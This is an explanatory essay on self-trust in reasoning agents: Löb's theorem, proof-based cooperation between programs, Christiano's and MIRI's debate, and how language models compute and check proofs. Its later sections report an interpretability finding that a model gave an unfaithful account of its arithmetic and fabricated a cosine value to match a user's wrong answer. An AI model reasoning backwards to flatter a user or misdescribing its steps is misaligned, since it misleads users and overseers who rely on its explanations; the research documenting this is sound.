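Critch calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and if its limit on proof length increases by a suitable amount for opponents with longer code. Any two fair programs cooperate with each other if their limits are large enough, even if different people wrote them in different programming languages.

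This cooperation is a problem for the idea that an agent should consider only what its action causes. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same time. A program that defects against FairBot never gets the payoff of 3 for defecting against a cooperator, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate. An agent that considered only causal effects could still conclude that it should print "defect", since its output can't affect the other program's and defecting would seem to raise its payoff from 2 to 3. The explicit descriptions proposed as a repair for the five-and-ten problem would have to avoid this mistake. If they change the agent's own action and hold the opponent's fixed, they will lead the agent to defect and lose the benefit of cooperation.

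FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect. PrudentBot, another program from the 2014 paper, avoids this by also requiring a proof that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. If the opponent also searches for proofs, PrudentBot has to prove that the opponent's search fails. Peano Arithmetic can't prove this without assuming its own consistency, so PrudentBot uses a stronger theory for that check.

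### Computer-checked results about programs that read each other

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove results of this kind in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. They study FairBot with a limit of k characters under the name DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its counterpart, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. The outcome of DupocBot playing against CupodBot was an open problem from 2022.

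The solution swaps the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere. The programs' theory is designed to treat the two actions symmetrically. It has a symbol for each action and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two symbols therefore turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length. It also turns DupocBot into CupodBot, and DupocBot's question, "does CupodBot cooperate with me?", into CupodBot's question, "does DupocBot defect against me?".

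So either both programs find a proof or neither does. If both did, CupodBot would defect, and DupocBot would have proved the false statement that CupodBot cooperates. A sound theory rules this out, so neither program finds a proof. Both fall back on their defaults, and for every limit k, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. CupodBot gets the worst payoff because no proof that DupocBot defects fits within the limit, even though DupocBot does defect. The solution applies to the particular theory that Duclaux and colleagues constructed, whereas the 2022 work allowed a range of theories.

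The swap also shows that two CupodBots defect against each other if k is large, because two DupocBots cooperate. Each CupodBot cooperates by default, but here each finds a proof that the other will defect. As in the five-and-ten problem, the outcome depends on which sentence the designer told the program to try to prove, whether or not that outcome is good for the program.

The Lean version has about 159,000 lines and took about two months. Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions and the statements, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. A small core program checks every step, so the correctness of a proof doesn't depend on who wrote it. A reader still has to trust the underlying library of logic and the ten definitions that determine what the theorems mean. Duclaux and colleagues say nobody had formalized this theory for programs with limited resources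 before.

Some matches remain undecided, such as DupocBot against CupodTrollBot. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent's code is exactly CupodBot's, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. The search fails against DupocBot, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot will cooperate too if it can prove this, but it would have to prove in at most k characters that a search through all proofs of up to k characters finds nothing.

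A proof that a search failed can't always fit within the same limit as the search. A program might look for a proof that it defects against itself, cooperate if it finds one, and otherwise defect. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so it defects. If every failed search had a proof of its failure within the same limit, there would be a short proof that this program defects, and the program would have found it. For DupocBot against CupodTrollBot, the answer depends on an open question about how long a proof must be to show that no proof of up to n characters ends in a contradiction.

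### Cooperation by simulation

A program can also simulate its opponent to see what the opponent does. If two programs both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld's "Robust Program Equilibrium" (2019) avoids this by ending the chain of simulations at random. With a small probability, say 5%, the program cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

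When two such programs meet, each level of simulation has a 5% chance of being the last, so a chain contains 20 programs on average. The last program cooperates, the one that simulated it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so both players always cooperate. If one player always defects, the other cooperates only 5% of the time. With Critch's payoffs, the defector gets 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1 on average, well below the 2 it would get by cooperating.

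The players here cooperate because the last program cooperates when it stops at random. If it defected instead, the same copying would make both players defect. Two FairBots cooperate without such a starting point, even though their default is to defect. The advantage of simulation is that a player doesn't need a theory for proving things about the opponent. It needs only the opponent's code, enough time to run it, and random numbers that the opponent can't predict.

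## Are heuristic reasoners exempt? The argument and its critics

Oesterheld's players cooperate without proving anything about each other. Many researchers expect capable machines to reason mostly without proofs too, and conclude that the Löbian obstacle won't affect them. Christiano argued this in detail in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay reproduced on Arbital.

### The argument

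Christiano imagines an agent A that wants what we want and estimates any quantity, empirical or mathematical, as well as people do. A is deciding whether to create an agent B, so it estimates how well things would go if B existed, as it would any other quantity. If A is as good at this as a person, its estimate won't be predictably too high or too low, so A will give B's existence the right weight without needing a proof that B reasons soundly.

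Two internal reviewers took a similar view when they assessed Fallenstein and Kumar's work on the HOL theorem prover, in reviews that Open Philanthropy published in 2016. One expected agents to be heuristic reasoners that use logic when it is useful, and doubted that foundational problems in logic matter to such systems. The other agreed with Christiano's essay and thought reflection was probably no problem for probabilistic reasoners that judge their own reliability by the kinds of evidence people use. This reviewer added, however, that anyone who finds the answer obvious has probably not engaged seriously with the other side.

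Put together, the argument is:

1. Capable agents will be heuristic reasoners.
2. A heuristic reasoner treats its own verdicts as evidence, which other evidence can override.
3. The Löbian obstacle arises only for agents that assert their own soundness.
4. So the obstacle does not constrain capable agents.

Premise 1 is a forecast, and the two sides hardly disagreed about it. Premise 3 needs rewording, because a proof-based agent that asserted its own soundness would be inconsistent. The obstacle arises for an agent whose rule for action won't let it approve an equal successor unless it asserts its own soundness. With that change, the premise is true of Löb's theorem, whose proof requires conclusions that are final and closed under inference, but other diagonal arguments don't require this.

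The conclusion can also mean several things. It may mean only that a heuristic reasoner can think about itself without contradiction, or that it can also rely on its later verdicts and its successors as much as they deserve, or that nobody has to study the matter to make AI safe. An argument for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others.

### Treating one's own verdict like a peer's

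Christiano thinks an agent should treat its own judgements much as it treats the opinions of wise peers. If a colleague you respect believes something, that is evidence for it, perhaps strong, but you would set it aside if you learned something she had overlooked. The soundness schema allows no such exception. Christiano adds that people have no axiom of self-trust and trust themselves to the extent that experience has shown them to be trustworthy.

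His example is the sentence X, "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability". If he learned that he assigns X a probability of 49%, he would change his mind and believe X. He compares this to learning "I assign Y a probability of 49%; also Y", where Y is some ordinary sentence. Nobody would stay at 49% after learning that, because it includes Y itself. Learning his credence in X likewise tells him that X is true, so his earlier opinion no longer counts.

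Y remains true after he comes to believe it, but if X is about his *present* credence, it becomes false as soon as he is more than 50% sure of it. If he notices this, he should reject X, which makes X true again. A reasoner that checked its credence every second and always revised it completely would switch between certainty and disbelief forever.

Whether the revising ends depends on details the example leaves open. If X is about his credence at noon, he can settle it at 12:01, because his new opinion can't change what he believed at noon. His noon credence was still on the wrong side, as any other would have been. If X is about his present credence and he stops checking, the revising ends with a false belief. If he keeps checking but moves only a tenth of the way toward 100% or 0% each time, his credence goes from 49% to 54.1%, then to 48.7% and 53.8%. It never settles, but it stays between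 45% and 55%, and smaller steps would keep it closer to 50%.

Revisable verdicts therefore avoid the contradiction. At worst, the reasoner misjudges one odd sentence. But revision only helps if there is time for it. An agent that must decide at noon whether to build a successor acts on its noon credence, and a correction at 12:01 may come too late. In Troll Bridge, the agent's opinion of its own reasoning affects which action it takes.

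Christiano also grants that treating verdicts as evidence doesn't explain how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, or what exactly it knows when it has learned this. He would also like to understand how the output of a reasoning process can count as evidence at all. He regards these questions as different from how an agent could license a successor, and expects them to need different techniques.

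### Heuristics that approximate something impossible

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director at the time, replied to the reviewers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). He accepted that real agents will rely on heuristics, but argued that if the heuristics approximate something that wouldn't work, they probably won't work well either. He added that diagonalization is not specific to systems based on logic, and that anyone who designs heuristics to reason about themselves should know what distinguishes reliable self-reference from the kind that fails.

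Soares is right that diagonal arguments reach beyond logic. They apply to credences, to forecasts that affect the weather, and to programs that do the opposite of what an oracle predicts.

His claim about approximations is less convincing as a general rule. No program can decide for every program whether it halts, but someone who knows how similar programs behaved can often predict this well. Similarly, the 2013 scheme lets a coherent reasoner know its credences to within any margin, even though it can't know them all exactly. Soares's warning applies if the heuristics imitate a theorem prover that certifies its own soundness. But Christiano's agent A imitates a good estimator, and logical induction shows that at least one ideal of that kind is possible, though far too slow to use.

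Soares could answer that this was not obvious beforehand. The paper on logical induction had not yet appeared when he wrote his comments. He cited it as a recent success in formalizing the common intuition that, since people more or less trust themselves most of the time, a probabilistic reasoner should be able to as well.

He agreed with the reviewers that practical advanced AI will almost certainly not be based on logic. He also mostly agreed with one reviewer that principled probabilistic reasoning would not have problems like those of formal proof. He accepted that there are plenty of good reasons to think the problem may not need solving yet, but he did not count the use of heuristics among them. The two sides therefore disagreed little about whether a heuristic reasoner can avoid contradiction.

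Soares defends studying logic, even if the machines won't use it, because it is the simplest setting for toy models of reasoners that cannot work out everything that follows from what they know. To describe an AI system that is unsure what a program does, a researcher has to write down claims such as "this program outputs 7", and logic already has the tools for that. He compares the research to pulling on a loose thread. Problems with self-reference can often be fixed in isolation, for instance by giving an agent a large but finite amount of self-trust, but MIRI wanted to use them to find the underlying gap in the theory of good reasoning.

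AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, considers every computable environment and plans the best actions. It is not computable, so it is not among the things it can consider. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic", because they exist outside their environment and are made of more powerful stuff. An agent that never meets anything like itself has no need to model self-referential reasoning. That reason doesn't apply to a machine that runs on ordinary hardware and can build a copy of itself, whether it reasons by proof or by rules of thumb.

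A toy model can mislead if its difficulties come from the features that make it a toy. The Löbian obstacle comes from finality and closure, which heuristic reasoners lack. But heuristic reasoners still cannot be right about every sentence that refers to their own verdicts, because that general result requires only a computable reasoner and a language that can describe the reasoner.

### People and program analysers

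Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, objected to this line of research in an online discussion of Christiano's probabilistic scheme. He wrote that people seem perfectly able to predict their own future behaviour despite Löb's theorem, and that he had seen no argument why AI should be different.

The example does not require people to be exempt from Gödel's theorems. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in a notebook entry called *Gödel's Theorem*, denies that the theorem makes people superior to machines. If he is right, then a physical mechanism, the brain, already has a workable kind of self-trust. One participant in the discussion agreed but said that nobody understands human self-trust well enough to write a program that has it, and valued the scheme as a step towards such a program.

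Steinhardt's other example was program analysis, the use of programs to check other programs. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property of its behaviour, but analysers routinely prove such properties of particular programs. Suppose an analyser checks that a program never uses memory before reserving it. It may return a proof that the program meets the requirement, a counterexample showing that it doesn't, or the answer "unsure". Analysers usually look for conditions that are sufficient for the property but may not be necessary, so they reject some good programs but never approve a bad one.

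An analyser can also run on its own code, and according to Steinhardt nothing special happens when it does. An AI that used an analyser to check a proposed change to itself could try a different change whenever the result was "unsure".

His critics replied that such analysers avoid Löb's theorem because they are narrow. A person chooses the property to prove and designs the proof's overall structure, and the analyser fills in routine facts. One critic had written a checker that tracks the types of the values a program stores, instruction by instruction. It worked well for well-structured programs, but its author did not know how to make a program invent the proof structure itself. An AI limited to structures supplied by people would have large gaps in its abilities. And to prove that its own future decisions would be good, it would have to assume that its own proof system is sound.

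Answering "unsure" protects the machine from contradiction, but whether it also preserves self-trust depends on what the machine is checking. A theorem prover evaluating a successor with the same theory and the same general rule for action will answer "unsure" however long it searches, unless it has a special construction to help it or does the successor's planning in advance. This is the Löbian obstacle. A narrower property may be easy to prove, such as that a successor can't change a particular file because a small piece of code that it can't modify blocks every attempt. That proof holds whether or not the successor's reasoning is sound.

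The participants also disagreed about how far such proofs can go for learned systems. One argued that for many popular AI designs, nobody had any idea how to prove that inputs of a certain kind always lead to outputs of a certain kind. Steinhardt called this false. He thought researchers could prove that a program stays within a well-defined range of behaviour, and that they were already relatively good at proving that a modified program behaves much like the old one. Requiring a successor to behave much like its predecessor is safe, but it also limits how much the successor can improve.

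### Can learning get around uncomputability?

One might hope that learning from examples would get a heuristic reasoner past the limits on what programs can compute. Shalizi worked out an argument of this kind as an amusement in *Probably Algorithmically True* (2003), and warned that it contained at least one fatal error.

No algorithm can decide, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether it is a theorem. Shalizi suggests training a neural network to do it approximately, by drawing sentences at random and picking the network that misclassifies the fewest. According to statistical learning theory, with enough examples this network is very probably almost as good as the best network of its size. Larger networks can come closer to any given function, so slowly increasing the size should push the error rate towards zero, even though every network is an ordinary program.

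Shalizi does not identify the fatal error. In his covering note, *Learning Your Way Around Gödel's Theorem* (2003), he says only that it cannot be fixed "save on pain of circularity". The most likely source of the error is the labelling of the sample. To count a network's mistakes, one must already know which sentences in the sample are theorems. A search for proofs can confirm that a sentence is a theorem but not that it isn't one, so labelling the whole sample would require the procedure that the network is supposed to replace. Arbital's *Learning and logic* raises the related difficulty that any system that learns logic from examples can train only on sufficiently simple sentences.

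Even if someone supplied the labels, a small error rate would be less impressive than it sounds. Any method of drawing random sentences puts at least 99% of the probability on some finite list of them, so a table of the right answers for that list is wrong at most 1% of the time, even though it gives no information about any other sentence.

Every such network N mislabels at least one identifiable sentence. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence R that is provably equivalent to "N labels R a non-theorem". If N labels R a non-theorem, the theory can prove this by calculation and so proves R, which means N is wrong. If N labels R a theorem, the theory can prove that too and so refutes R. A consistent theory can't also prove R, so N is still wrong. Training N further produces a different network, which mislabels a different sentence.

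Similar limits apply to learning from experience. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, there is another program that always outputs the digit it didn't predict. So no computable learner can learn to predict every computable sequence. Gordon Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* (2025) studies learners who know that the sequence comes from a certain list of possibilities. If we ignore the limits of computation, such a learner can always succeed by using the first possibility on the list that fits the data. Belot finds that strategies of this sort become severely limiting when the learner has to be computable.

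A heuristic reasoner can still be right about nearly everything it meets, and R may be a sentence that nobody would ever ask about. But a machine choosing its successor has to evaluate a system similar to itself, so it can't assume that sentences about its own verdicts are rare. Its record on random sentences is then a poor guide to how often it is wrong.

### Trusting a successor unlike any before it

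A heuristic reasoner relies on a track record instead of a proof of soundness. Suppose a machine has checked 1,000 of its successor's decisions and found no mistakes. If the successor made mistakes in 0.3% of such decisions, the machine would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one, so it can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. That confidence extends only to further decisions of the same kind. The main reason to build a more capable successor is to have it make decisions that the machine can't check, and the track record doesn't include those.

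Christiano answers that no agent has to judge a successor far more capable than itself. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply to more than thirteen times the original ability, and by then the original design work is obsolete, so he thinks in terms of "tens" of changes, not billions. If each change had an independent 1% chance of corrupting the successor's goals, ten changes would all go well about 90% of the time, while a billion would almost certainly include at least one that corrupted them. When a change brings only a small gain, the old system can still follow the new one's arguments, evaluate its finished work and watch it operate.

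Others wanted much more certainty. One participant in the online debate considered a whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a person's brain, that modifies itself many times. This participant knew of no way to be confident enough in most of the changes except through formally verified proofs. The participant added that a convincing case that ordinary human reasoning is enough would be a reason to regard the Löbian obstacle as less important in practice. Christiano's count partly supports such a case by reducing the number of changes. But it covers only the period until the first system's work is obsolete, after which that system's successors will have successors of their own to judge.

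The argument about agent A also assumes that its estimate of B is not predictably wrong. This is a strong assumption even without self-reference. Suppose a machine rates 100 equally good candidate successors, with random errors that average zero, and chooses the one with the highest rating. That candidate is the one it overestimated most. If the errors follow a bell curve, the rating will on average be too high by about 2.5 times the size of a typical error. The machine therefore predictably overrates the successor it chooses, even though no individual rating was biased.

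One of the 2016 reviewers gave an example of this from machine learning. Q-learning, a common method for training systems by reward, systematically overestimates future reward because it values each situation by the highest estimate among the available actions. A later version, double Q-learning, reduces this bias by choosing the action with one set of estimates and valuing it with another. The reviewer thought this kind of research was more promising than theorems about a reasoner's long-run behavior, because it was more important to know whether a fixed system is behaving reasonably now. Soares agreed that the work was worthwhile, but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI.

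A second opinion can correct an error only if it doesn't make the same error. If both opinions rest on the same mistaken idea about what makes a successor trustworthy, they will agree and both be wrong. A heuristic agent can accept too many successors, while a proof-based agent refuses too many, so avoiding contradiction doesn't guarantee the right amount of self-trust.

### Self-trust as a problem in learning theory

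Vanessa Kosoy approaches agents through learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from data and how quickly. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she proposes that an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. A theorem about learning then has the form "whichever environment in a given set the agent is in, its behaviour will approach the best possible for that environment".

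Self-trust fits this form. The question becomes whether an agent comes to act on its later verdicts in environments where they are reliable and to ignore them where they aren't, rather than whether it can prove those verdicts correct. The designer proves the theorem about the agent from the outside, so the agent need not prove anything about itself. This removes the circularity at the centre of the Löbian obstacle but introduces other difficulties.

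Suppose that in one possible environment, action A leads to a good outcome forever and action B to a bad one, while in another the outcomes are swapped. The agent can find out which environment it is in only by acting, and by then its choice is irreversible. Kosoy calls such actions traps, and no learning algorithm can guarantee good results if both environments are possible. Handing control to a successor may well be a trap.

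Even without traps, an agent may learn so slowly that a theorem guaranteeing it will eventually learn is of little use. For example, a terminal might give a reward only after someone enters the right password of 20 binary digits. Every mistake can be undone, but there are more than a million possible passwords, and a wrong guess reveals little about the right one.

**Environments that contain the agent.** Most theorems assume that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. A practical agent can consider only hypotheses that it could feasibly simulate, and these usually don't include an environment with other agents of similar ability. Reflective oracles let such agents predict each other, but only if they all use the same oracle. Kosoy objects that this would require someone to coordinate their designs centrally.

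She is also doubtful about relying on track records alone. Without a theory, she writes, it is very hard to be confident that results will extend to new domains, larger scales or different algorithms, and a successor may differ in all these respects. She hopes that theory and experiment together will support such extrapolation, even if the theory can't produce numerical predictions by itself.

Another researcher suggested a way around the problem of having only one try. An agent that reasons logically can imagine many similar situations, and so get a lot of practice before its first real attempt. Kosoy objected to using this idea to justify particular algorithms. She argued that if learning theory shows that no agent can have a certain property, an agent that uses logic can't have it either. She wanted someone to define the supposed benefit of thinking ahead precisely enough to prove whether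 any agent can obtain it. The proposal does not yet include a rule for deciding which imagined situations are similar enough to the real one.

### Whether anyone has to solve it in advance

Christiano argues that if heuristic reasoners avoid contradiction and can learn to trust themselves about as much as they should, the problem needs little attention now. People will probably solve it while developing human-level AI, or they can safely leave it to such an AI. A machine that reasons as well as a person can also judge a system's reliability as well as a person can, so the only question is how much it helps to do this work early.

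Christiano considers several objections to waiting. One is that a careful AI might correctly refuse risky changes while less careful competitors race ahead. He agrees that early research could save time here, but has seen no strong argument that it would save much. Another is that the first AI might reject a valid pattern of reasoning and design successors that also reject it, making the mistake permanent. He replies that an effective reasoner provisionally accepts whatever patterns lead to correct predictions, including the laws of arithmetic. The history of mathematics supports him to some extent, since people have argued over rules of reasoning and changed them.

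He worries most about errors that the new system has acquired a motive to hide. He thinks these are much easier to avoid than bugs in general, because the faulty system would have to behave almost exactly as intended while pursuing a slightly different goal. Ordinary bugs appear in situations nobody expected, and the same surprise is unlikely to disable several independent supervisors at once. This argument is probabilistic and depends on the supervisors being independent, which may not be true of an earlier version of the same system, trained in the same way.

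Soares and Fallenstein took the opposite view of delegation in *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, choosing problems that they believed people could not outsource. They held that building an aligned system, one that acts in people's interests, requires theory that building a misaligned one does not. If so, developers could reach human-level AI without solving these problems, and they would then have no reason to trust it to solve them.

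Christiano's argument avoids this difficulty by assuming that A shares our values. Without that assumption, good self-trust can make matters worse, because an agent with the wrong goals that is excellent at judging successors will choose ones that keep those goals. The Löbian obstacle would at least have slowed it down. The researcher who proposed holding soundness as a belief outside the theory similarly told a critic that guaranteeing that a subordinate reasons validly doesn't settle how it will act on its conclusions.

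Soares guessed that he and the reviewers disagreed about relevance mainly because they differed on how hard it is to align a very capable system without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He did not think Löb's theorem was the main issue. He was also more hopeful than they were that basic research could influence which kind of advanced AI comes first. Both disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted that heuristic reasoners are free of paradox.

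The reviews informed Open Philanthropy's decision to give MIRI $500,000 in 2016, instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years that it would have considered to support rapid growth. Its technical advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its judgement of the research's potential particularly tentative.

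Christiano and Steinhardt were two of the four advisers, so that agreement is not independent support for the exemption argument. Even so, Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of the four about MIRI's work. The reviewer who had endorsed his essay expected people to build systems by training them to reason well, and thought people could judge the reliability of those systems only from experience.

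## How trained systems reason: heuristics, written steps and checked proofs

In 2016, MIRI and its reviewers argued about whether capable machines would be heuristic reasoners. Researchers can now compare both sides' forecasts with large language models, neural networks trained to continue text.

A deductive system should apply one rule to every case, so a network that adds by carrying digits should handle unfamiliar numbers as well as common ones. A deductive system's conclusion should also depend on its steps, and the system should accept whatever its other beliefs imply. A heuristic system would combine many clues, none of which settles the answer. Its stated reasons might differ from what produced its conclusion, and its estimates for related claims might conflict.

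One system can be heuristic in some respects and deductive in others. A clerk who multiplies large numbers on paper recalls 7 × 8 = 56 from memory and then follows a strict procedure. A neural network's outputs are not deductions merely because the network performs a fixed calculation. A program that labels numbers "probably prime" also follows exact rules, and its labels can still be wrong.

### Addition inside a network

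A neural network could in principle learn the general method for adding and subtracting that schools teach. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues identified the components that several language models use to answer short problems such as 226 − 68. They ran a model on one problem, replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different problem, and recorded whether the answer changed.

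The researchers found that a small share of the neurons accounted for most of the model's arithmetic performance, and that each responded to a simple pattern. They did not find a procedure for carrying or borrowing. For 226 − 68, one neuron might add support for all answers between 150 and 180, while another adds support for answers that end in 8. The model gives the answer with the most combined support. One real neuron, in layer 30, added support for the outputs "5", "005" and "05", and the researchers classified it as responding to results between 4 and 6. It also added support for 948 and 891, which are far outside that range.

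When the researchers switched off the neurons for one pattern, accuracy fell more on problems with that pattern than on others. They concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorized table.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum and another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9, which together gave 95.

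A model can find an exact sum by combining a rough estimate with the sum's last digit. If the estimate is never off by more than 4, only one number in the possible range has the right last digit. A model that always adds correctly may therefore not be using the carrying method taught in school.

The same final-digit features were active in texts with no written sum, for example when the model had to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. A memorized list of sums would not transfer to such texts. But the features handle only particular digits, so they are less general than a rule for adding numbers of any length.

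Lindsey and colleagues traced these steps in a "replacement model" rather than in Claude itself. *Circuit Tracing* describes this as a copy in which easier-to-read components replace parts of the original network and imitate them. A trace is therefore a hypothesis about the original, which the researchers tested by changing the original's internal activity. The method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Both studies examined older models that answered immediately, whereas a current model can write out a long multiplication or run a program to do it.

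### Whether the written steps produce the answer

When asked how it had got 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The trace of its internal computation contained no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, separately from learning to add.

That explanation came after the answer. If a model writes its steps first, it can read them before it answers, so they may influence the result. Lindsey and colleagues traced what happened in three short calculations of this kind:

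- **The steps were real.** The problem was to multiply the square root of 0.64 by 5 and round down. The model wrote that the square root is 0.8, and the trace showed it working this out.
- **The step was a guess.** The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down. The model wrote down a value for the cosine, but the trace showed no sign of a calculation that could have produced it.
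- **The model worked backwards.** The problem was the same, but the user added that they had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine is 0.8, which gives 4. According to the trace, it had started from the user's 4 and chosen a cosine to fit.

The cosine of 23,423 is about 0.755, so the right answer to the last two problems is 3. In the third case, the model wrote a derivation that reached the user's wrong answer. The only false line in it was the one a reader would need a calculator to check.

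Three examples from a small model show that this can happen and suggest when to expect it, but they can't establish how often it happens. A model doesn't need its written steps if it already has the answer from memory or from the user. It does need the intermediate results when a problem is too long to solve in a single pass through the network, much as a person needs paper to multiply two eight-digit numbers. Written steps may therefore be more faithful in long calculations than in short ones, although a model can still guess at any single line.

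For someone who only wants a correct answer, whether the steps support the conclusion matters more than whether they caused it. A proof can be valid even if its author guessed the theorem before finding the argument, as mathematicians often do.

### Probabilities for related questions

Another test compares a model's answers to logically related questions. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass, its other forecasts about that bill must be consistent with that figure. Paleka and colleagues generated sets of such questions automatically and compared the probabilities that language models gave (*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, 2024). The table lists four of their checks with invented examples.

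| Check | What the probabilities must satisfy | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 100% | 60% that a bill passes, 60% that it doesn't |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of the same question get the same figure | 60% that a bill passes, 50% that parliament approves it |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, Q is at least as probable as P | 30% that it passes by March, 25% that it passes by June |
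| And/or | P and Q have the same total as "P and Q" and "P or Q" | 50% and 40% for two bills, but 30% for both and 80% for at least one |

Paleka and colleagues measured how serious a failure is by calculating the guaranteed profit a trader could make from it. In the first example, the trader sells a $1 ticket on each outcome for 60 cents. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the trader collects $1.20, pays $1 and keeps 20 cents whatever happens to the bill. The traders in logical induction exploit the same kind of mismatch, but a logical inductor only has to remove such opportunities in the long run, while these checks apply to a model's current answers.

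Forecasters with fewer inconsistencies also tended to be more accurate on questions whose outcomes were already known. This makes the checks useful for questions about the distant future, where nobody can measure accuracy yet. But a forecaster can pass them without knowing anything, since answering 50% to every question satisfies all four checks in the table. That forecaster fails a further check, which requires the probability of P times the probability of Q given P to equal the probability that both are true. Its answers multiply to 25%, but it gives 50% for both being true.

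Inconsistent answers are evidence that a model does not reason deductively. If it gives different figures for two wordings of the same question, its beliefs aren't closed under even the simplest inferences. A perfectly consistent model would not necessarily be a deductive reasoner, since its figures could still be estimates that it later revises. Paleka and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how consistent the strongest current models are.

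### A model that proposes and a program that checks

A proof checker supplies the strictness that the network lacks. The most common one in this work is Lean, the language in which Duclaux and colleagues verified their results about programs that read each other's code. A typical system works as follows:

1. A person or a model states the theorem in Lean.
2. The model writes a candidate proof as Lean code.
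3. Lean translates the code into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against the rules of Lean's logic.
4. If a step fails, Lean returns an error message. The model corrects the step or tries a different approach, and the loop repeats.

The model can therefore guess, copy or reason badly without getting a false theorem accepted, provided that the check rejects any proof that uses "sorry" or adds new axioms. Lean's keyword "sorry" lets an author leave a gap in a proof, and a new axiom may be false.

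In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues say that language models are good at mathematics but too unreliable for research, which is the usual reason for pairing them with a proof checker. The checker rejects incorrect proofs, so many attempts can fail without harm as long as one succeeds.

AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, made the approach widely known in 2024. It combined a language model with a search for proofs in Lean. Together with a geometry system, it solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that a general-purpose model from OpenAI solved five of the six problems a year later, scoring 35 of 42 points. The model used no tools and wrote its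 proofs in ordinary language, which showed that finding proofs at this level does not require a formal language. Former medallists graded the proofs.

Ordinary proofs need expert readers, and few are available for any given problem in research mathematics. In February, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and acknowledged that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. By August, it had added machine checking. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten new results. A model generated the arguments, and OpenAI's staff helped write them up and formalize them. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that each result came with a formal proof that anyone can recheck by machine.

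In this work, the model found the arguments, people prepared manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalized the arguments in Lean, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, followed the same order in September. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the search took about 88 hours, and formalization and verification took another 17.

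### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it attributed them to an internal model and estimated that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, one of its commercial products. The Indian Express, citing a Scientific American article, reported in *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* that nearly all came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI had used a large group of agents.

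The model had received about 4,000 problems, so the 372 groups correspond to roughly 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims a full solution for 63% of the 372 and a solution of special cases for another 27%.

Most reports say that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, but they use different totals. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Verge, gives 300 formalized results for 719 manuscripts. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counts only 162 manuscripts with a checked main result, or 22%. Since 162 is about 44% of the 372 groups, the outlets may have counted different things. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave about 42%, although OpenAI had promised to add more formal proofs.

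Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and that two others used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more, some of them to repair proofs. Lean would have rejected a formal version of an argument with that wrong sign. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae, he is concerned about the majority that have not been formalized.

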